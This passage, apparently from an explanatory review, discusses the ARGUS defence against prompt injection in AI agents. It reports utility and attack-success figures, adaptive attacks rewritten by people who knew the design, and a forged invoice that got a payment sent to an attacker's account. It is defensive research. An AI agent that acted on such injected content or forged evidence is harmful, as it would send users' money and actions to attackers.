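ARGUS kept more of the agent's usefulness than the other defences that reduced attacks this far. The comparison leaves out CaMeL and FIDES, but ACE, which also plans before reading, shows the difficulty. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task only 34.1% of the time with ARGUS, compared with 38.4% with no defence. Even when ARGUS blocked the attacker's action, the agent often didn't take the right one.

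ARGUS gives up the guarantee that CaMeL and FIDES aim for, because the models that mark passages and judge evidence read the attacker's text and an attacker can try to fool them. Most of the protection comes from the first step; without it, attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. Weng and colleagues also had people who knew the whole design rewrite each attack, which raised the success rate to 5.9% overall and from 2.5% to 15.0% for instructions passed between agents. The rewriters used records of earlier runs, but each final version got only one try, a much weaker test than the repeated searches Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they studied.

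One of the rewritten attacks used a forged invoice that listed only the attacker's account. ARGUS let the payment through because every argument of the payment traced back to the invoice and nothing in the invoice contradicted the task. Tracing evidence can show that a payment follows from an invoice, but not that the invoice is real. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and checks with the issuer, which would have to come from outside the agent's context.
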